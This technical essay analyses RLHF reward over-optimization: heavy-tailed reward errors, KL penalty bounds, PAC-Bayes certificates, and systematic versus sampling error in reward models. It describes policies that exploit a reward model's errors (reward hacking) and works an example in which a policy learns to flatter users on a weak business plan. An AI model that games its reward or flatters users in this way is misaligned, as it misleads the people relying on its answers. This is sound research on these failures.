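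For example, suppose that a response's reward exceeds T with probability 1/T³ under the original policy, and that training raises this probability to 10/T. If T is 1,000, responses with rewards above T go from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. If T is one million, the average reward rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

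The construction works for a language model too, because each response's new probability depends only on its old probability and its reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed true reward cannot change much when the KL is close to zero. So when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous learned reward and almost no KL, but no more true reward than the reference policy.

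The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, in which case the true reward might rise too. Training would also usually have to sample an extreme response before reinforcing it, and a score thousands of times the usual size would be easy to spot in the logs.

They add that a bounded reward rules out the infinite case. Every reward model technically has bounded scores, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs. In practice, it matters whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. A developer can clip the scores, but this may distort the goal. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

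Assuming that errors are bounded also does little to strengthen the guarantee. Errors between −B and B are sub-Gaussian with scale B, so their average can rise by at most B√(2KL). When the KL exceeds 2 nats, this limit is more than 2B, the largest rise possible within that range, so the bound is vacuous. Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 and 10 nats, well above this threshold.

### Light tails are not enough

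Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward under π* grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if both are normal with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, π* raises the mean true reward by σ_V²/β and the mean error by σ_X²/β. When the two standard deviations are equal, half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward.

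This result depends on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They also show that a natural weaker condition is too weak. Let the true reward V follow a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise let it be zero. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all the very high scores belong to ordinary responses that the reward model happens to overrate. Selecting for ever higher scores leaves the true reward close to 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favor the top of the range from −1 to 1.)

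Something similar can happen when answers are either right or wrong. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study a system that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more. As n grows, accuracy first improves because of the higher average, then falls toward zero because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers.

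Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one after n = exp(d²/(2s²)) samples, where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, this happens at about 3,000 samples, or a KL divergence of about 7 nats. Every tail in this example is as light as the bound requires, so the bound holds, but it allows enough error to cancel the gain.

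Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true reward is also the most likely reason for the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed. With independent, light-tailed errors, more optimization should keep improving the true reward, but in Gao's experiments the true reward eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

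### What the tails look like in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

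They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy gains an enormous amount of score with a small KL. A stronger search might find better sequences.

These are measurements of the learned reward, because nobody could observe the errors themselves. If the learned reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, since a heavy-tailed error would have to cancel against an equally heavy-tailed true reward. Tail shape is also hard to estimate reliably. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model of the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. In Zhou's study of a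 toxicity classifier, the scores of four language models looked strongly heavy-tailed, but all four had light tails once a change of scale removed the ceiling at 1. An apparent difference in tail shape of 0.28 on 2,000 prompts shrank to 0.009 on 30,000.

Later checks on ordinary responses mostly agree with Kwa and colleagues. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal for both correct and incorrect answers, with some outliers on individual questions. The two groups had different variances, which is the condition that matters in Yano and colleagues' analysis. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. The full score distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores fit a normal tail in every example.

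In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a KL penalty to find token sequences that the same Skywork model overrates. The model's scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. They kept rising as the policy moved away from its reference, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The setup was artificial, because the Skywork model received the policy's raw token numbers without the prompt. The heavy tail also appeared in the scores of the trained policy's responses, whereas the theorem concerns the reference policy's. Still, the result shows that a normal-looking tail on ordinary text is weak evidence about how the model scores responses that an optimizer can find.

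In a more controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the learned reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the reward's tail heavier. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With penalties based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of the chi-squared penalty, the score usually leveled off. These penalties increase more than KL does when a rare response becomes vastly more probable, a change that adds very little KL in the heavy-tailed construction.

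### How developers use the penalty now

The σ√(2KL) bound depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of whether developers limited that movement by setting β, stopping training early or both. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at the same KL. The penalty yields more learned reward but no more true reward.

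According to Lambert, developers have mostly replaced the early feedback controllers with a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training code. Developers can also periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports RLHF experiments in which these resets worked better than a lower β or a β that shrank during training. The suggested reason is that each reset anchors the policy to a region already found to be good in the previous round. A reset also returns the measured KL to zero, but the bound's σ must then describe errors on the new reference policy's responses, which training has already selected for high scores.

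Evidence is mixed on what reasoning models lose when developers drop the penalty. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that training without the penalty gave larger gains on the MATH benchmark, but training with it better preserved the model's calibration and factual accuracy. The paper attributes the smaller gains to how heavily the penalty falls on tokens to which the reference model assigns very low probability, which new lines of reasoning may require. In Lambert's work on TMax, a recipe for agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

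A policy trained without the penalty does not necessarily drift far. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model, even when more distant ones would score as well. For agents that take 20 or more turns, the greater danger is a mismatch between the copy of the model that generates responses and the copy being trained. In TMax, instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes now control this mismatch.

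## The two KL terms computed for one policy

The complexity KL compares two distributions over hypotheses, while the policy KL compares two distributions over responses. To compute both for one fine-tuned language model, we must first decide what counts as a hypothesis. A natural choice is a setting θ of the model's weights, which determines a policy π_θ. Work on reinforcement learning uses PAC-Bayes this way. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a basic bound in which P and Q are distributions over a class of policies, and in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) they are distributions over parameters.

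Suppose someone draws θ from Q for each prompt and then samples a response from π_θ. The responses follow an average policy, π_Q(y|x) = E_Q[π_θ(y|x)]. Drawing θ from P instead gives another average policy, π_P. For every prompt x,

KL(π_Q(·|x)‖π_P(·|x)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Whether θ is drawn from Q or P, the response y is then sampled from π_θ, so the ratio of the two probabilities of the pair (θ, y) is Q(θ)/P(θ), and the KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs is KL(Q‖P). Discarding θ cannot increase the divergence, because the response alone carries no more information than the pair about whether θ came from Q or P.

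The converse fails because different weights can produce the same outputs. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function they compute. If P gives the swapped version a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the original all the rest, a Q that puts all its probability on the swapped version has a complexity KL of 1,000 nats and a policy KL of zero. An RLHF penalty that keeps outputs close to the reference policy's therefore does not bound the complexity KL.

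The inequality also compares π_Q with π_P, which need not be the RLHF reference policy. If P is centered on another policy, the complexity KL can be smaller than the policy KL.

### Adding up over prompts

The hypothesis can also be a decision rule, which assigns each prompt one fixed response. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, treat a stochastic policy as a mixture of such rules. The policy draws a rule from Q and gives the response that rule assigns. They prove that any policy can be written this way if the set of rules is rich enough. The policy's expected reward is the average of the rules' expected rewards under Q, so a PAC-Bayes bound on that average also bounds the policy's expected reward.

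Their problem resembles RLHF. A system such as a recommender has logged its actions and the resulting rewards, and the learner wants a better policy without trying out new ones. *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same view of policies and associates the prior with the logging policy, which collected the data. The logging policy therefore has the role of π_ref in RLHF.

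A policy does not determine its mixture, however, and the choice can change the complexity KL enormously. Take the model that answers "yes" 90% of the time after training and 50% of the time before. Its policy KL is 0.37 nats at every prompt. With 10,000 prompts, two ways of writing the same pair of policies as mixtures are:

- P tosses a separate fair coin for each prompt, and Q tosses a separate coin that lands on "yes" 90% of the time. The divergences add up, and the complexity KL is about 3,700 nats.
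- P chooses with equal probability between "always yes" and "always no", and Q chooses "always yes" with probability 0.9. The complexity KL is 0.37 nats.

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the PAC-Bayes slack is 0.43 for the first pair and 0.021 for the second.

The first construction is the one Sakhi and colleagues use to prove that every policy is a mixture. More generally, whenever P chooses responses independently across prompts,

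KL(Q‖P) ≥ Σ KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x)),

where the sum runs over all prompts. The two sides are equal if Q is independent across prompts too, and any dependence in Q adds to the left side. If the policy has moved by 10 nats at each of n different prompts in the sample, the complexity KL is at least 10n. With one label per prompt, the slack is then at least √(10n/(2n)) = √5, or about 2.2, which is vacuous at every n. Even a policy KL of 0.1 nats per prompt leaves a slack of at least 0.22, however many prompts there are.

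A bound of this form with such a prior can never certify an improvement over the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the change-of-measure inequality limits the rise in average reward at a prompt to √(KL/2), where KL is the policy KL at that prompt. Averaged over the sampled prompts, the rise is at most the square root of half the average policy KL. The bound's slack is at least that large, so it cancels any gain on the sample. Under an independent prior, knowing the best response to one prompt gives no information about the best response to another, so a learner could do well on every sampled prompt without that being evidence that it will do well on a new one.

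A prior with shared parameters avoids this problem. For their practical policies, Sakhi and colleagues give each action a a vector of weights θ_a, and score the action in context x by multiplying those weights by fixed features of x. The policy adds Gaussian noise to the weights and takes the action with the highest score. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same unit variance and means μ₀ and μ, then

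KL(Q‖P) = ½ · ‖μ − μ₀‖².

A change to one weight can alter the policy's behavior in thousands of contexts, but it adds to the PAC-Bayes KL only once, because the number of contexts does not appear in the formula.

Sakhi and colleagues tested this on four classification datasets, converted so that the learner saw only whether the logged label was correct. They fitted μ₀ to 5% of the training data and used the rest to generate the log, so P did not depend on the log. One of their new bounds guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an improvement over the logging policy in every setting they tried. An older bound, which London and Sandler had used to derive a learning method, did not guarantee an improvement in any of them.

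These results do not transfer easily to language models. A log records the reward of only the action taken, so the learner must reweight the data to estimate how another policy would have done. In these experiments the largest weight equals the number of actions, and the bounds loosen as that number grows. The loosening is manageable when the actions are a classifier's labels, but not when they are all the possible responses to a prompt.

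### One trained model

RLHF usually produces a single vector of weights. A continuous prior, such as a Gaussian, gives any single vector a probability of zero, so the complexity KL is infinite. To get a finite value, one can add noise to the trained weights, compress them, or choose the model from a finite list of candidates.

Suppose a model with 7 billion weights has a policy KL of 10 nats at every prompt, and someone evaluates it on 10,000 prompts with rewards between 0 and 1. The table gives the complexity KL and the slack at 95% confidence for several choices of P and Q. The example ignores the small changes that noise and compression would make to the policy.

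| How P and Q are defined | Complexity KL (nats) | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian P, with Q on the trained weights alone | Infinite | Infinite |
| P independent across prompts | At least 100,000 | At least 2.2 |
| Equal Gaussian noise around the old and new weights, with each weight moved by 1% of the noise's standard deviation | 350,000 | 4.2 |
| Weight change stored in a one-kilobyte file | About 5,600 | 0.53 |
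| One of 20 checkpoints listed in advance | 3.0 | 0.024 |

The policy KL is the same in every row. With Gaussian noise, the KL over weights is large because the model has 7 billion weights, even though each contributes only 0.00005 nats. More noise would reduce this KL, but too much would ruin the model.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that compression worked on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The researchers first trained a teacher with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using far fewer adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its weight change was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

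On three of the four sets of tasks, each with roughly 440,000 to 500,000 prompts, the bound subtracts 7 to 8 percentage points for generalization to new prompts. This implies a complexity KL of around 5,000 nats. For the teacher, the same method would give a KL of about 70 million nats and subtract around 900 percentage points. The two models behave similarly, but only the student has a useful bound. Across the four sets, the student's certified accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's.

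The teacher's training used no KL penalty, so a developer can set β to zero and still certify the resulting policy if its weight change compresses well and a program can check the reward. A large β would not have made the teacher's file small enough.

The checkpoint list gives by far the smallest complexity KL. With a uniform prior over M checkpoints, selecting the one that scores best gives a complexity KL of ln M nats. The list must not depend on the evaluation sample, but the checkpoints can be any distance from π_ref. With 20 checkpoints, the complexity KL is 3.0 nats, even though the chosen policy is 10 nats from π_ref. The data-processing inequality still holds, because π_P is now the average of the 20 checkpoints instead of π_ref. The complexity KL measures how much the evaluation data influenced the choice among checkpoints, while the KL from π_ref measures how much training changed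 the model's outputs.

### The weight on each KL

Minimizing Catoni's bound and maximizing the RLHF objective both give an exponential reweighting of the starting distribution. Each additional nat of KL adds 1/λ to Catoni's bound and subtracts β from the RLHF objective.

In PAC-Bayes, sampling error determines the best weight on the KL term, 1/λ. This weight is about 0.001 for 10,000 examples and a KL of 10 nats, and at a fixed KL it falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Nothing comparable sets β, and the RLHF objective gives developers no reason to lower β at that rate as they collect more comparisons.

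The PAC-Bayes coefficient of 0.001 and a typical RLHF β of 0.05 multiply different KL terms, and reward-model scores are not confined to a range of 1, so the coefficients don't show that RLHF penalizes movement 50 times as heavily. They can be put in the same units if the prior is again independent across prompts, and Q is also independent across prompts and changes the policy only at the n sampled prompts. The complexity KL is then n times the average policy KL on those prompts. A penalty of 1/λ per nat of complexity KL is therefore the same as a penalty of n/λ per nat of average policy KL, and the PAC-Bayes objective becomes the RLHF objective with β = n/λ.

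This match is exact, but the bound is useless where it occurs. Besides the KL term, Catoni's bound contains the term λ/(8n), which now equals 1/(8β). With β = 0.05 this term alone is 2.5 for any amount of data, so the bound is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. A larger β shrinks the term, but the bound still cannot certify an improvement over π_ref. With a single prompt, however, a decision rule is a response, and the two KL terms are equal. A bandit bound can then use the policy KL directly as its penalty and still become tighter with more data.

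Even when a penalty comes from a valid bound, tuning its coefficient can remove the guarantee. London and Sandler's method, as Sakhi and colleagues describe it, penalizes the squared distance between the new weights and the logging policy's. This penalty came from a PAC-Bayes bound, but its coefficient is tuned on held-out data. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the resulting objective may no longer bound the policy's true performance, and that optimizing it can produce a policy worse than the logging policy. They therefore minimize the whole bound with its original coefficients. For the same reason, a β chosen because it works well in practice provides no guarantee.

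*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also gives the policy KL and the sample size separate roles. The policy learns from n prompts, with the usual objective of reward minus a multiple of the policy KL. The analysis uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when someone replaces one training prompt. If the change is small, performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on new ones. The upper bound on the gap between the learned and best policies shrinks roughly like 1/√n, while the coefficient on the policy KL stays fixed and no complexity KL appears.

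Li and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the learner has access to the true reward for every prompt and response, and that this reward is a linear function of known features. Their theory therefore covers error from too few prompts, but not error from an inaccurate reward model.

### A theorem that contains both

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that contains both KL terms. They draw n prompts and sample K responses to each from a policy π_θ. Their empirical objective Ĵ(θ) is the average learned reward minus β times the average log ratio ln[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. They clip each log ratio to [−τ, τ] because a few responses can have extreme values. The target J*(θ) is the expected true reward minus β times the exact policy KL. The learned and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1.

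For Q, a distribution over weights, Ĵ(Q) and J*(Q) are averages over θ drawn from Q. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every suitable Q satisfies

|Ĵ(Q) − J*(Q)| ≤ S + E_Q[C(θ)] · √L + β · E_Q[T(θ)],

where S, the sampling term, is

S = (1 + 2βτ) · (1 + 1/√K) · √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2n) ].

The policy KL is never negative, so any lower bound on J* is also a lower bound on the expected true reward. The theorem therefore appears to provide the certificate that RLHF lacks.

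S accounts for the error from using a limited number of prompts and responses. It is the only one of the three terms that contains the complexity KL. The factor 1 + 2βτ is the range of a single measurement, since the reward can vary by 1 and the clipped penalty by 2βτ. More responses per prompt reduce S only up to a point, because they don't remove the error from having too few prompts. If the policy is one of 20 checkpoints, with β = 0.05, τ = 10, δ = 0.05, and four responses to each of 10,000 prompts, S is about 0.06. With a million prompts, it falls to about 0.006.

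The reward-shift term, E_Q[C(θ)] · √L, bounds the difference between the average learned reward and the average true reward. Both objectives subtract the same exact policy KL at this step, so it cancels and only the learned reward's error remains. L is the mean squared value of that error on the prompts and responses used to train the reward model. C(θ) accounts for the policy's different mix of prompts and responses. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between each pair's probability under the policy and its probability in the training data. C(θ) is 1 if the two distributions match, and it grows at least exponentially with the KL between them. Evaluating the policy on more prompts changes neither C(θ) nor L.

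The last term, T(θ), is the average amount by which clipping changes the log ratio of a response from π_θ. It too stays the same as n grows, because a larger sample only improves the estimate of the clipped objective. A higher threshold τ reduces T(θ) but increases S.

Tang and colleagues use this trade-off to recommend a clipping threshold, τ. With 10,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, their rule clips the most extreme 4.4% of log ratios. With a million prompts, it clips 0.44%. The sample size therefore sets this parameter of the KL penalty, although it does not set β. Because the theorem assumes that τ was fixed in advance, they call choosing it from the evaluation data a heuristic. For a fixed total number of responses, they also recommend sampling one response to each of many prompts.

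With β = 0, the bound would remain valid, the clipping term would disappear, and S would be smaller. A positive β can keep C(θ) down by holding the policy closer to π_ref during training. The policy KL therefore affects the reward-shift term, where it limits the damage from a flawed reward model, while the complexity KL affects only sampling error.

The proof of the sampling term has a gap. A PAC-Bayes proof swaps the order of averaging over samples and over hypotheses, so the sample's distribution must not depend on the hypothesis. The prompts meet this condition, but the responses do not, because they are drawn from π_θ, which changes with θ. Tang and colleagues bound the exponential moment for each θ using that θ's own responses, average over θ drawn from P, and apply Markov's inequality. They never define a single random draw that supplies responses for all values of θ at once.

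The work on verifiable rewards shows how to supply one. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick samples from the same probabilities by adding random noise to the model's score for every possible token and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise distribution does not depend on the weights, so an evaluator can in principle draw the noise before choosing a model. Each response is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights, so the swap is valid. The same step appears to repair Tang and colleagues' proof without changing their formula. With a finite list of checkpoints, sampling separate responses from each one is enough, but an evaluator cannot score one checkpoint on another's responses without correcting for the difference in their output probabilities.

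A smaller problem is that Tang and colleagues apply Markov's inequality for one fixed λ but then choose the best λ for each Q. That choice depends on KL(Q‖P), which can depend on the sample. A standard correction adds a logarithmic term like the ln(2√n) in the earlier bound, which is about 5 nats for 10,000 prompts. When P is uniform over M checkpoints and Q picks one of them, the KL is always ln M, so the best λ is known in advance and no correction is needed.

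These repairs make the sampling term sound, but they do not produce a certificate. Tang and colleagues report no experiments and do not compute their bound for any model. The 0.06 in the checkpoint example covers only S, and a full bound also needs L and C(θ). Tang and colleagues acknowledge that L typically cannot be determined from pairwise preference labels. C(θ) depends on how often the policy produces responses that were rare in the reward model's training data.

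## Sampling error and systematic error in a reward model

PAC-Bayes bounds cover errors that shrink as the sample grows. If all of a reward model's errors were of that kind, enough human comparisons would fix them, and it would matter less that the policy KL doesn't depend on sample size. The importance of the difference between the two KL terms therefore depends on how much error would remain with unlimited comparisons.

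Suppose a developer trains a reward model r_n on n comparisons. With ever more comparisons from the same raters, about responses from the same source, its scores would approach those of some limiting model r_∞. Once all scores are on a common scale, the proxy error for a response is the sum of three differences:

learned reward − true reward = (r_n − r_∞) + (r_∞ − rated reward) + (rated reward − true reward).

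The difference r_n − r_∞ is sampling error, which includes the effects of careless clicks and an unrepresentative batch of prompts. The other two differences are systematic error. The limiting model r_∞ can differ from the rated reward because the reward model is too small or because its training relies on a false assumption about how raters choose. The rated reward differs from the true reward when raters, on average, misjudge quality.

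Random labeling errors, such as careless clicks, can do less harm than expected. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The highest reward a policy could reach still grew with the number of comparisons, much as it did without the noise. If the reversed labels had instead favored longer answers regardless of content, the model would have learned that preference more accurately from more comparisons.

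### Responses missing from the data

Some errors would vanish with unlimited data but not with any amount that a developer could collect, because they concern responses that the source of the comparisons almost never produces. If that source is the reference policy, each comparison contains two of its responses. A policy 10 nats away can concentrate on responses that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts, and raters would have to make about 1.1 million comparisons to see 100 of them. At 20 nats, they would have to make about 24 billion.

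A reward model may need fewer, because it can generalize from similar responses. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a straight line in √(ln M) almost perfectly fit the highest true reward that best-of-n selection reached. If that line continued, achieving the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward models, a line in ln M fit nearly as well, and it would require 150 million. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the tested range, but either would be a huge amount of human labeling.

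The limiting model r_∞ also depends on which policy generated the responses in the training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model that cannot match the raters exactly learns the best fit for the responses in its data, much as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve is accurate only there. The trained policy produces different responses, for which a different fit would be better. Even unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's responses would not remove this error.

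Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. For each response, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the reference policy, and the pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. If both responses have become 22,000 times as probable, the weight is about 490 million. The proven bound on the reward model's estimation error is proportional to the largest possible weight and falls roughly like 1/√n. Reweighting therefore turns a systematic error into a sampling error, but removing that sampling error may take an impractical amount of data. In tests on summarization and chat, periodically retraining the reward model this way produced better policies than standard RLHF.

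Developers can also ask raters to compare the trained policy's own responses. Responses that were rare in the old data then become common, so a few thousand comparisons may fix an error that would otherwise have taken billions. This does not correct errors that the raters make.

### A policy that learns to flatter

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The reference policy gives a plain answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The flattering answer is less useful, but raters like it better. Assume the reward model has learned the raters' average scores exactly, so the raters' misjudgment is the only error.

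Raters score the flattering answer 0.3 higher, so with β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.3/0.05), or about 403. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 4 to 1, and the policy flatters 80% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 3.2 nats.

| | Plain answer | Flattering answer | Average, reference policy | Average, optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
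| True reward | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.498 | 0.339 |

Suppose 10,000 raters each score both answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single prompt and the reference policy as the prior, the complexity KL equals the policy KL of 3.2 nats. At 95% confidence, the policy's average score in the sample is within 0.024 of its rated reward. With a million raters, the margin would be about 0.003. In both cases, the true reward is 0.40 below the rated reward. The bound is correct, but it doesn't cover this difference, so it can't tell the developer how good the answers are.

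The σ√(2KL) bound on the proxy error applies to the gap between rated and true reward. The smallest σ that satisfies the bound's assumption here is about 0.163, so at a KL of 3.2 nats the average error can rise by at most 0.41, and it rises by 0.40. However, calculating σ requires knowing how much the raters overvalue flattery, which cannot be determined from their scores.

A larger β reduces the damage. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 17% of the time and has a true reward of 0.466. This is still worse than the reference policy, as is the result at every other β, because the penalty only limits how far the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model wrongly favors.

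*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general condition under which RLHF increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. For any β, the optimal policy is more sycophantic than the reference policy if exp(r/β), averaged over the reference policy's responses, is higher for sycophantic responses than for the others. The exponential gives high scores disproportionate weight, so a few highly rated sycophantic responses can meet this condition even if sycophantic responses usually score lower. The analysis uses the exact probabilities with which raters prefer each response, so the effect does not come from sampling error.

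Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the reference policy is confident in its own answer and almost never agrees with a false claim. But in the example, a 1% chance of flattery was enough to produce the effect because β was small. In experiments, they found that reward models often score sycophantic responses higher, and that the policy's behavior shifted in every setup they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. To use it, a developer must first identify which responses agree with a false claim, which preference labels do not record.

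### Over-optimization without biased raters

Sampling error can also mislead a policy even when raters are unbiased. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analyze a choice among three responses in which the raters' preferences follow the true reward, apart from random noise. The best response appears in many comparisons and a poor one in very few. If the true rewards of these two responses differ by 1, a rater prefers the poor one about 27% of the time. If the poor response appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance, a learner may have no other evidence about that response.

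They prove that this can cause failures in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in several related methods. For any number of comparisons and any β, there are cases where, with probability at least 9.9%, the policy's true reward is more than 0.15 below the best available on a scale from 0 to 1. That probability is about the 37% chance that a poor response expected to appear once appears exactly once, times the 27% chance that it wins its comparison. Staying close to the starting policy does not prevent the failure, but more comparisons involving the poor response would.

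Gao and colleagues found over-optimization in a larger experiment that also excluded rater bias. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, supplied every label and later scored the trained policies, so its labels were correct by definition. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. As they optimized policies against these smaller models, the policies' scores from the gold model first rose and then fell.

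Part of the error was sampling error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's labels barely better than chance. With more data than that, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. For a reward model with 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to better policies and less over-optimization.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models needed more data or just more training. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

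The rest of the error is harder to classify. With 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models led to higher gold scores. This may mean that small models cannot represent the gold model's preferences, which would be systematic error, or that large models learn more from each comparison. Gao and colleagues suspect that the eventual fall in gold score comes mostly from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They also note that their setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Their experiments therefore show that over-optimization can occur without biased raters, but cannot measure how much biased raters would add.

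### Reward models trained on separate data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split comparisons labeled by real people into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. In runs with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the two scores agreed closely at first, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimization.

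Comparing the two reward models is close to testing a spam filter on new messages. Before policy training starts, there is no reason to expect one reward model to overrate a given response more than the other. If a gap between their scores opens during training, the policy has exploited errors specific to one half of the data, which is sampling error. Errors shared by both reward models do not affect the gap. In the flattery example, 5,000 raters in each half would give the flattering answer about the same high score, so the gap would stay near zero while the true reward fell by 0.16. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because their two reward models may fail in the same ways.

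They also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different stages of training. The reward model had predicted much more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. This comparison can detect errors that the two halves share, but not errors that the crowdworkers also make. However, much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies.

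Bai and colleagues ran another experiment that concerns responses missing from the data. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of responses from an early model, and a second on the same number of comparisons, two thirds of which involved responses from improved models, including policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. Since the amount of data was the same, the likely cause is that raters had seen more of the high-scoring responses that optimization favors. However, Bai and colleagues did not keep the pool of crowdworkers fixed, and they think its quality probably improved over the project.

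### Errors that survive an ensemble

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining reward models removes their errors. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the selection of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

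The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked a favorite from 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining were more likely to overrate the same responses, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that Bai's split may understate the problem, since Bai's two reward models started from models pretrained on the same text.

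An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so errors that differ between them partly cancel. In best-of-n selection on summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining and 90% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining.

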